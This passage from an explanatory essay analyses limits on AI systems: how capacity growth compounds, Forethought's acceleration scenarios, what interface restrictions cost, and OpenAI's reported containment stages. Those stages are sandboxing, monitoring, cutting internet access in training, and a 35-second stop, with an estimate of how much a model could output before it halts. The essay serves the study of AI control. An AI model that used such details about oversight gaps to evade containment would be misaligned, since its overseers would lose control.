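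Long delays slow exponential growth much more than short ones. With three-month cycles, growth in the first year falls only from 65% to 60%. With three-year cycles, which are closer to the time it takes to build a chip factory, each capacity grows about 16-fold in nine years instead of 90-fold. If only processing grows, under the weighted product, even three-year cycles make little difference. Processing grows 7-fold in nine years instead of 8-fold, because its earlier gains add little to its later growth.

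A capacity that reaches a physical limit becomes a fixed factor, as if people had decided to hold it there, and the other capacities keep growing under the equations for that case. The effect on influence again depends on the formula. If software improved processing capacity by a factor of 10¹² while the interface stayed the same, influence would rise 10,000-fold under the weighted product but by less than 50% under the CES formula with an elasticity of 0.5.

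Those figures treat effective compute as processing capacity, which probably exaggerates the effect. Forethought estimates that software's remaining potential amounts to about four jumps in ability, each as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The physical limits are also very uncertain. For software, Forethought starts from a guess that the first AI at the level of top human experts will take 10²⁹ operations to train, about 100,000 times as many as a person needs to learn. It then allows for software to become 10⁷ times more efficient than the human brain.

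The limits could take effect well before progress becomes extremely fast. In one of Forethought's scenarios, software rapidly improves by a factor of about 1,000 and then slows down, and further progress has to wait for better chips and new factories. In another, the feedback loops in software and chip technology never accelerate by themselves. Growth begins slowly once robots can build chip factories, but eventually becomes very fast because the physical limits are far off.

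A narrow interface would affect the three loops differently. Software research takes place on computers, so a system that can run experiments could do much of it without any outside connection. New chips require factories, suppliers and workers, which a system can't reach through a text screen unless people cooperate. Forethought's estimates of the chance of acceleration exclude human obstacles such as regulation, which would probably slow the two chip loops most. Restricting a system's access to the outside world is therefore a weak way to slow the growth of its processing capacity, though it may still limit what the system can do with that capacity.

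### What a limit costs

Limits usually make an AI system less useful, because people want these systems for their effects on the world. If the warehouse company lets its planner control one arm instead of ten, the planner can do less damage, but it also moves 60 boxes an hour instead of 600. Removing its access to the purchasing account may prevent more harm without reducing the number of boxes it moves. Limits reduce usefulness least when they remove effects the task does not need.

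Giving a system only the affordances it needs works well if it has one job. A general assistant has to book travel one day and edit a company's software the next, so it needs almost every affordance for some task. Its owner can still grant access separately for each task, but then someone has to decide each time. If the assistant proposes an action every second and a person needs 30 seconds to check each one, requiring approval makes the work take 30 times as long.

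Aguirre thinks Tool AI could still transform medicine, science and education. Bengio and colleagues expect Scientist AI to speed up research by proposing hypotheses and designing experiments. Under both proposals, work would go somewhat more slowly because people would have to approve or carry out many of the actions. This delay matters more if competitors don't accept the same limits.

OpenAI has adopted a limit on the interface that is less burdensome than most. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reports that, after a series of incidents, the company said in October 2026 that it would no longer let its most advanced models use the internet during training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes three stages, starting with containment. During research, the company keeps models in sandboxes (isolated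 computing environments). When its own staff begin to use a model, it tests the model's alignment and monitors its behaviour closely. After release, it adds protection against misuse by the public.

The Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞 (2026), in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, reports that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and that OpenAI can stop the output of its research jobs within 35 seconds of an order. At 100 tokens a second, one copy of a model could write 3,500 tokens in that time, and a thousand copies could write 3.5 million. The 35 seconds begin only after somebody has noticed a problem and given the order.

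The restriction does not limit processing capacity, which training is meant to increase. It probably causes OpenAI little inconvenience, because no customer depends on a model that is still in training, and the model can practise on stored copies of web pages instead of live ones. A finished model is much less useful without connections, so OpenAI chooses to restore many of them at release. The protection from the earlier isolation depends on whether the company's tests find dangerous behaviour before then.
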